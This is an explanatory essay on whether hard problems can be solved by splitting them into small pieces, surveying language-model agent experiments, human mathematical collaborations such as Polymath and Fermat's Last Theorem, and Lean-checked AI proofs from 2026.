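The failures on easy problems are still evidence, most of all against the claim that splitting a problem takes little more work than letting one person work on it. Finding out whether a critic likes an album doesn't require a new concept or a huge tree of subproblems. If a group can't answer such a question in pieces with reasonable effort, it is probably because passing on context takes a lot of work even when all the ideas are familiar. A scientific problem would have more context to pass on, and some of it would be harder to put into words.

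Better software might reduce the overhead of splitting up work. In a trial of "microtask programming", a system automatically generated short, self-contained jobs, such as writing part of a function. Developers completed 1,008 of these jobs, in under five minutes each on average, and produced 490 lines of code and 149 tests. They could work with little context because the system determined what needed doing next, but they still needed about two jobs for every line of code.

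## Experiments that split tasks among language models

The tree about an album review ran for two months but contained only 195 pieces of work. Researchers who use language models as the workers can run millions, but at that scale even very rare mistakes matter. If a model gets each step right 99.999 per cent of the time and every step has to be right, it will complete a million steps only about once in 22,000 tries. To complete them 99 per cent of the time, it could make only about one mistake in a hundred million steps.

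No language model is that reliable, but asking a model the same question several times and taking a vote among its answers works surprisingly well if the steps are small.

### Voting on every step

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 99 per cent of the time and, as the worst case, all its wrong answers are the same. We keep asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead. For every series of votes that the wrong answer wins, there is another with the right and wrong votes swapped. That series has *k* more right votes than wrong ones, so it is 99<sup>*k*</sup> times as likely. The chance that the wrong answer wins is therefore about (1/99)<sup>*k*</sup>.

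With a required lead of three votes, about one step in 970,000 fails, and a million steps all succeed 36 per cent of the time. With a lead of four, about one step in 96 million fails, and a million steps all succeed 99 per cent of the time. The model then answers each question only slightly more than four times on average. Each extra vote in the required lead allows the model to complete a task about 99 times as long.

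This calculation assumes errors in the votes are independent. Suppose one step in 100,000 is worded in a way that usually leads the model to the same wrong answer. That answer will almost certainly win the vote, and the chance that a million steps include no such step is again about 1 in 22,000.

Copies of one model are especially likely to share mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) attributes this to their common training, the wording of their prompts and the way they influence one another. Mixing models from different developers helps only partly. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimates how often mixed groups would still choose wrongly, using correlations measured between pairs of models from different families. If each voter is right 80 per cent of the time,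 even an unlimited number of voters would choose wrongly 4 to 18 per cent of the time for most of those correlations.

### A million moves without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. The player has to move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that had to write out the whole list of moves rarely succeeded with more than six disks, which take 63 moves.

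Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, which saw only the previous move, the current position and a fixed rule. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the agent had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. The agent wrote down its move and the new position for the next agent. It didn't need to know how the game had gone or how many moves remained.

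All the agents were copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. An answer needed a three-vote lead to be accepted. The agents made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, which took more than three million answers. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that using the small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. A stronger model would have cost more even if it had never made a mistake.

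Voting would have been far too expensive with bigger pieces, which is a strong argument for small pieces, quite apart from safety. At an error rate of 1 per cent per move, an agent that had to make 1,000 moves in one answer would get them all right only about once in 23,000 tries. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task would then cost more than 10,000 times as much as with one move per agent.

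Shared mistakes did occur, and to reduce them Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 per cent of the time, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. In one very long answer, the agent tried to take a disk from underneath the smallest one. It raised the possibility that "the stacks are not as we think" after finding three legal moves where the rule implied there was only one.

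One move needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some agents read a list from the wrong end and treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg where the top disk was disk 2. These agents all made the same illegal move with disk 13. They then happened to write disk 13 in two different places in the list, which split their votes between two wrong answers. The vote would have been closer if they had all written it in the same place.

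In this experiment, people decided how to split the task and supplied the method for solving it. Meyerson and colleagues did this to test models' ability to follow a plan separately from their ability to think of one. They noted that models usually suggest the same rule when asked, and that a simple program can solve the puzzle. The agents were like Turing's clerk, who follows a table of rules that someone else wrote. The experiment shows that agents that make mistakes can still finish a very long calculation, but it does not test whether they could have come up with the rules themselves.

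### One agent or several

In most useful work, nobody can give each worker an exact rule. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of more realistic task. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, look at the results and decide what to do next. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, and kept the tools, prompts and maximum computation the same.

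The agents worked in four kinds of team. In the first, they worked separately and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work and checked it. In the third, the agents debated until they agreed. The fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion among the workers. The table shows the percentage of tasks each kind of team completed, averaged over the models.

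| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 31.9 | 34.7 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8 | 28.2 | 34.6 |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Teams of agents did much better than a single agent at financial analysis. To assess a merger, one agent could read the news, another the official filings, and a third could examine the effect on the company's operations. None of them had to wait for the others. A single agent did these tasks one after another and didn't do any of them in enough depth.

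In Minecraft, the block-building video game, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. These tasks were almost exactly as complex as the financial ones by Kim and colleagues' measure, so complexity alone doesn't explain the difference in results. They attributed it to the order of the steps, because each action in Minecraft changes what an agent can do next.

Bad splits also contributed to the Minecraft losses. A single agent made a stone wall in three actions by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe took one action and every agent could already see the inventory. A sensible coordinator would not have split this task. The losses are therefore better evidence about how much splitting a short task hurts performance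 than about whether long sequential tasks can be split.

It is also unclear whether the single agents and the teams used equal amounts of computation. Kim and colleagues describe the total number of reasoning tokens as matched. But they also report that single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as teams with a coordinator, with nearly the same overall success rate. Those two results are consistent only if the teams used more tokens. If so, the Minecraft result is even worse for teams, and some of their gain in financial analysis may have come from extra computation.

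Kim and colleagues also concluded that adding agents stops helping once a single agent can do about 45 per cent of the tasks. This threshold correctly predicted 15 of 16 results on software bugs and command-line tasks, but each result came from only 20 tasks and was uncertain by about 20 percentage points. The statistical effect behind the threshold also became weak once Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six kinds of task. On the office tasks, agents that debated did slightly better than a single agent, even though the single agent already managed 63 per cent.

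A smaller test on web research combined strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. This is surprising if the coordinator does most of the hard thinking, as some critics believe, but it also doesn't support the hope of building a capable system from weak workers.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, limited the number of tokens that each system could use for thinking. Each question required finding several facts in turn, such as the birthplace of the architect of a country's tallest building. With 1,000 tokens, single agents got 41.8 per cent right on average and the best kind of team got 38.8 per cent. With 10,000 tokens, single agents got 42.6 per cent. Teams whose members all worked on the whole question did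 almost as well, with between 42.0 and 42.3 per cent, but teams that divided the question into steps or subtasks got only 38.7 and 39.9 per cent.

Tran and Kiela gave a mathematical reason to expect this. An agent that receives a message from another agent has only the information that was passed on. A single agent that has read everything could write the same message for itself, so it has at least as much information. Splitting the task can therefore help only if the single agent uses what it has read poorly, or if the team does more work.

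Real models often make poor use of long or confusing texts. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than a team that worked step by step. At 70 per cent, the team did clearly better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead.

### When models choose the split

EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an early test of factored cognition on GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. GPT-3 got 66 per cent of simple nested sums right when it wrote out the steps, but only 15 per cent when it had to answer at once. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17 and 2 per cent. Worked examples showed the model which steps to take. On word problems, where it had to work out which sums to do, it did hardly better than guessing, with or without worked examples.

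Recent models can choose useful splits for some tasks. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) built a system whose coordinator is at first given only the length and the beginning of the text it has to answer questions about. It then writes short programs that look at parts of the text, send pieces to copies of itself or to smaller models, and combine the answers.

One of their tests required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, although it could easily read the whole list at once. It scored 58 with one level of workers, and 76 with up to three levels, where workers could call on workers of their own. Deeper trees therefore worked better on this test, which is the pattern Ought had hoped to show.

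This is limited evidence, partly because the test had only 20 questions. Letting GPT-5 write programs, without any workers, was enough to raise its score to 43.9, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. On questions about large collections of code, it scored 58 without workers and 62, 66 and 58 with one, two and three levels of them. The list was also easy to split, because the question showed what to look for in each entry. Still, the coordinator found the split without having the whole text in view, which critics of factored cognition often doubt is possible.

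Some subtasks depend on the answers to others. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which the model marks these dependencies when it splits a problem. Each worker then receives the earlier answers it needs. Researchers gave the model a few general examples of splitting, which did not have to come from the same kind of problem. The system improved results only above a certain problem size, as supporters of splitting problems into small pieces would expect. But these were toy problems, chosen so that researchers could lengthen them without requiring new ideas to solve them.

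Meyerson and colleagues also tried letting models decide how to split a task. One agent proposed ways to break a multiplication into two simpler problems, others voted on them, and the system repeated this up to five levels deep. With enough votes, it multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers correctly about 95 per cent of the time. This is a harder test than the Towers of Hanoi, because a bad split could make the answer wrong. But the model had certainly read about long multiplication during training.

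### Splitting a proof into lemmas

Proof assistants make it much safer to let a model choose how to split a problem, because they check how the pieces fit together. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model first tries to prove a statement directly. If it fails, another model sketches a proof that relies on several smaller claims. Workers try to prove these claims and can split them again, and the proof assistant Lean checks the complete proof.

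Lean would have caught Hugh's mistake in counting sums, because it would have rejected the step from his copies' correct answers to the wrong total. A bad split in Lean can waste a lot of work, but it can't produce a false theorem.

A valid split can still be useless, because one of the smaller claims may be false or as hard to prove as the original statement. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (2026) instructs the model to write lemmas that are correct and easy to prove, to state every assumption so that a worker can prove each lemma in isolation, and to make the final combination as trivial as possible. These are almost exactly the conditions for a self-contained subtask, but a model can satisfy them only if it already has a good idea of how the proof should go.

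*MechMath* (2026) describes a system that first attempts the whole proof. It uses Lean to find where the attempt fails, then turns each failed part into a separate problem with all the context it needs. The split therefore comes from one solver's attempt at the whole problem. This may often be a sensible way to work, but it is closer to an integrated solver with assistants than to a group of workers who each see very little.

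*WybeCoder* (2026) compares splitting a job into subgoals with having one agent keep revising its own attempt. The job was to write programs and prove that they worked correctly. Splitting was clearly better for Gemini 3. The single agent was better for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it was especially efficient when computation was limited. There was anecdotal evidence that, on larger jobs involving sorting programs, the agents that split the work kept making progress over hundreds of model calls. So splitting doesn't reliably beat letting one agent continue, even when the proof checker Lean removes the risk of combining the pieces wrongly.

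Models might get better at splitting tasks with practice. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train a model to decide when to delegate, how to word the subtasks and how to combine the results. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) explains why such training is difficult. A program can often check the final answer, but nobody knows the right answers to subtasks that the model has just invented. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem in 2018 because a hand-written program supplied their splits.

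*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* trains the model to write its own marking criteria for each subtask. An outside judge helps it learn to write good criteria, and the model then learns to solve subtasks using its own marks. This worked better than training on the judge's marks directly. But the same model invents, solves and marks each subtask, so one misunderstanding could affect all three steps. That may be acceptable if a program checks the final answer, but it would be a poor way to oversee work that nobody can check as a whole.

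### Problems with no known method

All these experiments used problems that people already knew how to approach. The Towers of Hanoi and long multiplication have standard methods, and a financial analyst knows which documents to read about a merger. Even when the models had to decide how to split a problem, they could often rely on similar examples from their training. Such tasks are practical because researchers need to know the right answers to score the results. So nobody has yet run the experiment that Yudkowsky's challenge calls for, in which workers with a narrow view have to find an idea that none of them has met before.

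Few of the workers were restricted to small, fixed pieces of the task, either. GPT-4.1 mini was given only one position at a time in the Towers of Hanoi, but the agents in Kim and colleagues' teams could use tools, decide what to do next and often discuss the whole task with one another. If such a team solved a hard problem, that would show that teamwork is useful, but it might not show that the problem can be solved without a capable agent that understands it.

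A better test would use problems that people solved only after the models' training ended and whose answers a program can check. A single agent would work on the whole problem, and a tree of agents would work on it with the same total budget. Every agent in the tree, including the coordinator, would see only a short question and a few short answers. Researchers could then repeat the comparison with ten and a hundred times the budget. If the tree solved nothing at any budget while the single agent kept improving, that would be serious evidence that the decisive step has to happen in one mind. If the tree started far behind but steadily caught up, Christiano's tolerance for waste would look much more reasonable.

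## How human mathematicians have divided hard problems

Mathematicians have often solved problems for which nobody had a method, and they have left good records of who did what. Nobody gave the same problem to both one person and a crowd, so these records are not a controlled experiment. But the problems were far harder than judging a film review or solving a programming puzzle.

| Problem | People | Time | Length | Who had the whole problem in view |
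|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Wiles, later with Taylor | 8 years | 129 pages | Wiles |
| A first bound on gaps between primes | Zhang | Several years | Over 50 pages | Zhang |
| Better bounds on those gaps | One or two dozen active participants | About a year | 163 pages for the first phase | Tao, who led the project |
| Density Hales–Jewett theorem | 27, but mainly a handful | 37 days, then about six months of writing | 45 pages | Anyone who kept up with the discussion |
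| Classification of finite simple groups | About 100 authors | About 50 years | Over 10,000 pages | A few experts |
| Equational Theories Project | Over 50 | Under seven months | About 600,000 formal results | The organisers, in outline |

### Eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat claimed that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* for any whole number *n* greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved this in the 1990s after years of working alone, but other mathematicians had already turned the problem into a different one.

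In the 1980s, Gerhard Frey considered what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false for some prime exponent *p*. A counterexample *a<sup>p</sup>* + *b<sup>p</sup>* = *c<sup>p</sup>* would give a strange curve, *y*<sup>2</sup> = *x*(*x* − *a<sup>p</sup>*)(*x* + *b<sup>p</sup>*). Frey suspected that this curve could not be modular, though many mathematicians believed that all curves of its kind were. Jean-Pierre Serre worked out exactly what had to be proved to confirm Frey's suspicion, and Ken Ribet proved it in 1986. Proving that all curves in a class including Frey's were modular would therefore prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

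A curve is modular if a certain kind of highly symmetrical function predicts how many solutions its equation has in remainder arithmetic. For example, *y*<sup>2</sup> + *y* = *x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> has 4, 4, 4 and 9 solutions if we keep only remainders after dividing by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The function for this curve is the product *q*(1 − *q*)<sup>2</sup>(1 − *q*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup>(1 − *q*<sup>3</sup>)<sup>2</sup> and so on (the full formula has further factors, but they matter only for primes above 11). When we multiply it out, the coefficients of *q*<sup>2</sup>, *q*<sup>3</sup>, *q*<sup>5</sup> and *q*<sup>7</sup> are −2, −1, 1 and −2. Subtracting each from its prime gives 4, 4, 4 and 9 again.

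The remaining piece was self-contained, since someone could prove that the curves are modular without ever having heard of Fermat. Three people had worked out the split one after another, by passing on short, exact statements. But almost all mathematicians thought the remaining piece was out of reach.

Wiles began work on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986 and told hardly anyone. According to ThatsMaths' *Massive collaboration in maths* (2019), he kept up with new developments but worked on the proof without help. He announced a proof in June 1993. A journal editor then divided the manuscript among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz, kept asking Wiles about details until he reached a step that Wiles couldn't justify. Checking the proof in pieces exposed the gap, although each referee was an expert with months to spend on one part.

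Wiles spent about a year on the gap, for much of that time with his former student Richard Taylor. On 19 September 1994, he was trying to understand why one method had failed when he realised that it supplied what was missing from another method, which he had abandoned about three years earlier. This is good evidence for the value of remembering earlier attempts. A stranger who took over the problem in 1994 would have needed to know about the abandoned method, and Wiles had no reason to mention it until he saw the connection.

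Bailey (2026) points out in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem* that the final proof also relied on many earlier published results. Wiles would have had no route to Fermat without Frey, Serre and Ribet, which supporters of small pieces can fairly cite. But all three were experts who knew why their question mattered, and the remaining piece still took Wiles eight years. The case is better evidence that mathematicians can hand over a problem between long periods of individual work than that they can divide it into tasks lasting minutes or days.

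In 2026, AI agents broke the finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into small pieces. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's Claude model wrote a complete version in Lean in 11 days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems in 13 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had funding for a five-year project on the same theorem, ran the checks himself and confirmed the result in a blog post, Xena's *FLT* (2026). He noted that the proof follows the 1990s argument and adds no new mathematics.

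The formal proof covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, but others had already formalised a proof for 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. The two fit together because each theorem states exactly which exponents it covers. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents that had reproduced the formal proof. So even a very hard proof can be split into tens of thousands of checkable steps once somebody has found it. This is little evidence that anyone could have found the proof by working in such steps, especially as the agents were not limited systems.

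### From 70,000,000 to 246

The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. In May 2013, Yitang Zhang, who had published little in the field for over a decade, proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70,000,000. Until then, nobody had proved this for any fixed number without assuming an unproved conjecture. Green (2014), in *Bounded gaps between primes*, wrote that the result "stunned the mathematical world".

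Zhang's proof is about patterns of numbers, such as 0, 2, 6. Adding 5 to each number gives 5, 7 and 11, which are all prime. The pattern 0, 2, 4 is much less useful, because whatever you add, one of the three numbers will be divisible by 3. Mathematicians call a pattern admissible if there is no prime that divides at least one of its numbers after every shift. Zhang proved that if an admissible pattern contains 3,500,000 numbers, there are infinitely many ways to shift it so that it includes at least two primes. Those primes can't be further apart than the two ends of the pattern, and he found such a pattern less than 70,000,000 wide.

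Other people could therefore improve his bound by finding a narrower pattern, or by showing that a pattern with fewer numbers was enough. Mathematicians began doing both in blog comments within weeks. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, helped turn these efforts into Polymath8, one of a series of open online collaborations. *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014) collects the recollections of Tao and other participants.

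They soon had five groups, which Tao compared to a factory production line. Three of the groups worked on how evenly primes are distributed. A fourth used their results to calculate how many numbers a pattern needed, and a fifth looked for the narrowest pattern of that size. When the fourth group got the size down to 34,429, the bound fell to about 390,000. The fifth group didn't need to know where 34,429 came from, and a computer could check whether their patterns were admissible. After three months, the required size was 632 and the bound was 4,680.

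This collaboration is about as close as research mathematicians have come to factored cognition. Andrew Sutherland, whose main expertise was in another area, joined because he saw a subproblem that was essentially self-contained. Another participant admitted that he hadn't understood every detail of the paper he co-authored. The paper was 163 pages long, and nobody had to understand the whole argument during the work.

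But the production line followed the structure of Zhang's proof, so Zhang had already done the hardest part of choosing how to split the problem. Sutherland credited the project's success partly to a leader "who could see the whole picture". Many of the participants were experts, and several spent months on the work.

Someone also had to read the whole paper to check the result. Emmanuel Kowalski, one of the participants, went through it line by line and recalculated every numerical constant. He found only one minor mistake, and the journal's referees later found a few more. Kowalski warned that a paper of this length could have serious errors if people wrote its sections separately, without mastering the whole argument and without "a strong guiding hand like Tao's".

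The project greatly improved Zhang's method but did not find the better one that James Maynard announced as the group was finishing its paper. Maynard's argument was simpler and reduced the bound to 600. It did not need the new results on the distribution of primes, which had been the most difficult part of Zhang's proof and of the project's own work. Maynard had deliberately avoided competing with the project, but found the argument when he went back to ideas from several months earlier.

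Maynard then joined a second phase of the project, which lowered the bound to 246. Much of this improvement came from running his calculations faster and on more powerful computers. But the group also had at least one important new idea of its own, so the record doesn't support a rule that individuals have the ideas and groups only polish them. Under an unproved conjecture about primes, Maynard's method gave a bound of 12, and improving on that required raising a certain measure of efficiency above 2. For weeks, the participants raised it in small steps, from 1.845 to 1.937 to 1.951. They then thought of a trick that allowed a wider range of functions in the calculation, with a small loss elsewhere, and reached 2.018. Under a stronger conjecture, this gave a bound of 8, which they later reduced to 6.

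### A problem that didn't come in pieces

The first Polymath project tested more directly whether a group can find a proof. In January 2009, the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers pointed out that large groups had already tackled problems that naturally split into many subtasks. According to Nielsen's *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?*, Gowers wanted to know about problems that don't split this way.

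Gowers chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem. Take all strings of a given length made from the digits 1, 2 and 3. The pattern 1x2x gives the strings 1121, 1222 and 1323 when x is 1, 2 and 3, and these three strings form a line, as in a many-dimensional game of noughts and crosses. Now collect a fixed fraction of all the strings, such as one in a thousand. According to the theorem, if the strings are long enough, your collection must contain a complete line. The same is true for any larger set of symbols. Two mathematicians had proved this in 1991 with advanced methods, and Gowers hoped to find an elementary proof.

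Gowers and Michael Nielsen, a writer on open science, reported that 27 people posted about 800 substantive comments in 37 days (quoted in Open Access News, 2009). The resulting paper, *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (Polymath, 2009), gave the first elementary proof of the theorem and the first estimate of how long the strings have to be. *HJ numbers revisited* (2026) has since given a much better estimate. *The Polymath project* (Nielsen, 2009) notes that the successful approach was different from the one Gowers had proposed. The participants had therefore found a new direction together, which is evidence against the view that only one person working alone can do this.

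It is much weaker evidence for factored cognition, because the contributors each worked with the whole problem in view. The comments may have been short, but together they contained 170,000 words. Reading them would take over 11 hours at the speed of an ordinary novel, and mathematics takes longer to read. Anyone could see the original problem and the whole discussion, and Gowers and Nielsen compared the blogs to a shared working memory. Gowers had expected dozens of contributors, but the number settled to a handful, all of whom he knew personally.

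### A hundred authors and an unfinished case

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. Every finite simple group belongs to one of a few infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 authors proved this classification theorem in several hundred journal articles, published mostly between 1955 and 2004.

Gowers gave the classification of finite simple groups as an example of a problem that splits naturally. An author could take one case, assume that a simple group had certain properties, and prove that it must be on the theorem's list. The author didn't need to know how other people were handling other cases, but did need years of training. Even an early result, Feit and Thompson's proof that every finite group with an odd number of elements is built from the simplest groups on the list, ran to 255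 pages.

Somebody also had to make sure that the cases covered everything. Daniel Gorenstein presented a plan for the remaining work in lectures in 1972, and he and Koichiro Harada proved a theorem that helped divide it into two broad types. In the early 1980s, Gorenstein announced that the classification was complete, but nobody had finished the case of quasithin groups. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in 2004, in two books totaling about 1,300 pages.

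This was a failure of checking, even though the subtasks were well defined. A referee could have confirmed every step of any published article without learning that the proof of another case was missing. A proof assistant would have rejected the theorem until someone supplied the missing proof, but mathematicians in the 1980s had to rely on a few experts to keep track of the whole proof.

### Twenty-two million small questions

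The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, divided its work much more finely. A magma is any set with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. Rock-paper-scissors is a magma if *x* ◇ *y* means the winner between *x* and *y*. The order of the two players doesn't matter, so this magma satisfies the commutative law, *x* ◇ *y* = *y* ◇ *x*. But it doesn't satisfy the associative law, because (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors, while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock. This small example proves that the commutative law doesn't imply the associative law.

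*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 50 people determined, for every ordered pair among 4,694 laws, whether the first law implies the second. About 37 per cent of the 22,028,942 possible implications were true. Many implications were true or false for the same reason, so the participants needed to prove only about 600,000 results in Lean, and programs worked out the rest.

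Computers did nearly all of the easy work. They went through all 4.3 billion magmas with two to four elements, and 524 of these were enough to disprove 96 per cent of the false implications. By 16 October 2024, only 362 implications were unresolved. The project took another six months to settle those and finish the formal proofs. About two dozen implications needed special constructions, and the hardest took several contributors several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean.

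Even the hard cases could sometimes be divided among several people. Participants could work on a few implications with a single technique, without understanding anyone else's work, and Lean checked what they submitted. Automated checking mattered because many of the informal proofs contained serious errors, and human moderators could not have checked millions of results. Language models contributed little to the hard cases, but these models predated the AI proofs of 2026.

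Even so, Tao and his colleagues had chosen the problem because it suited a crowd. It came with a complete list of questions, most of which were easy and needed little background knowledge. According to Bolan and colleagues, the organisers still had to understand "the big picture" and the mathematics reasonably well, since they created tasks and reviewed definitions. The project is strong evidence that strangers can explore a large space of precise questions together, but weak evidence about problems for which somebody first has to think of the right question.

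### What the record leaves out

Mathematicians may work alone for reasons unrelated to how they think best. Universities and prize committees reward individuals, and ThatsMaths remarks that Wiles and Zhang didn't have to share the glory because they worked in isolation. In Polymath's retrospective, Maynard and another junior participant both worried that hiring and promotion committees might not count the time they spent on the project. If careers depend on personal credit, many famous proofs will come from individuals even if groups could have found them sooner.

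Failures by both groups and individuals are also missing from the record. The Polymath projects are unusual because their blogs preserve the unsuccessful attempts. The fourth project, on fast ways to find primes, achieved only a modest partial result, and several others stalled after a promising start. By contrast, groups that tried olympiad problems always solved them within 48 hours. Scientific American's *Project Polymath* suggests that famous conjectures may suit the method less well because experts already know all the dead ends. Many people must also have spent years alone on Fermat's Last Theorem and got nowhere, but nobody has counted them, so the success rates of groups and individuals can't be compared.

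Mathematicians' accounts of insight often suggest that it depends on a single mind. Henri Poincaré recalled stepping onto a bus and suddenly realising that transformations he had used to define certain functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Jacques Hadamard discussed this and similar experiences in a 1945 book. The realisation connected two subjects that Poincaré already knew, and a worker who knew only one of them could not have had it. But Poincaré thought that his unconscious mind had been trying out many combinations and had let through only the most elegant. If he was right, insight is a search followed by a selection, which is roughly what Christiano proposed to replace it with. The selection would be the difficult part, because it depended on a sense of elegance that Poincaré had developed over years. His explanation is a guess, because people can't observe their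 own unconscious thinking.

Alexander Grothendieck described a more gradual way of working. He compared a hard problem to a nut that softens in water until it opens easily, and to land that a rising sea slowly covers. He built a general theory until the solution followed from steps that each seemed natural. Other people helped write these theories down, but Grothendieck chose which ones to build, often long before anyone else could see their purpose.

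The strongest evidence against the idea of the lone genius is that people often make the same discovery at about the same time. Tao had begun to reach Maynard's conclusions before he knew of Maynard's work. Two people are unlikely to have the same rare idea within months of each other unless earlier work has made it easier to find. Zhang's theorem had drawn attention to the problem, and both men were modifying a method that Goldston, Pintz and Yıldırım had published years before. If either had been working on something else that year, the result would probably have come only slightly later.

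So the decisive step may not need any particular person, but it may still need someone who sees the whole problem. Maynard had been studying closely related questions as a graduate student and had read Zhang's work. Tao had worked through Zhang's paper and followed all five groups. Neither was working only from a number passed along by another group.

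## What the AI proofs of 2026 show about discovery and checking

In 2026, the solver with the whole problem in view was often an AI. Within about six months, AI systems settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and computers checked many of the proofs step by step. By contrast, the experiments with language models used problems that people already knew how to approach.

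An author using a proof assistant such as Lean writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language. Each step of the proof has to follow from a logical rule or an earlier result, and a small program called the kernel checks this by comparing symbols. For example, a library may include the result that the sum of two even numbers is even. To apply it to 6 + 10, the author has to supply proofs that 6 and 10 are even, and the kernel rejects the step if either is missing. An author can write "sorry" in place of a proof, but Lean then lists the gap among the theorem's assumptions. Once the kernel has accepted a result, later steps can rely on its statement without anyone rechecking its proof. Checking a step is therefore a self-contained subtask that requires the exact wording of the results the step cites, but not the plan of the whole proof.

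### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The hypothesis is that every input for which the function returns zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. These inputs, called zeros, determine how far the number of primes up to *x* can be from a standard estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error is never much more than √*x*. For example, there are about 279 trillion primes up to 10<sup>16</sup>, and the estimate would be wrong by a few hundred million at most.

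On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had found it with the company's Claude model. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. He published it without a paper for people to read, as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files averaging fewer than 100 lines each.

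Andrew Sutherland ran the checks at MIT the same day. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that Lean's kernel accepted every module. A second, independently written kernel checked the whole proof in 28 minutes. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes similar checks at the University of Waterloo. The kernels checked all 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on, so an obfuscated argument could not have passed.

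A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Volunteers had worked through four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had set out eight days earlier for any AI-written proof in Lean:

1. Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the theorem?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that exact statement?
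4. Does the proof exploit a bug in the checker?

Computers can deal with the last three. For the fourth, the volunteers used several checkers written in different programming languages, and two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. But people have to answer the first question, because a library could define the zeta function wrongly, and a proof using that definition could then establish something trivial. In this case, experts had settled the wording beforehand, and the formal statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that included this statement. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proved the Mathlib statement. To trust the result, a mathematician had to understand a short statement and the definitions behind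 it, but none of the 17 million lines of the proof.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. It passed the same kinds of checks, so the first version was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be. The length of a formal proof is a poor measure of its depth. A week before Alpöge's release, theHigherGeometer (2026) had pointed to a Lean library of 240 million lines that confirms the hypothesis only for zeros up to a height of 10<sup>8</sup>, which nobody had doubted.

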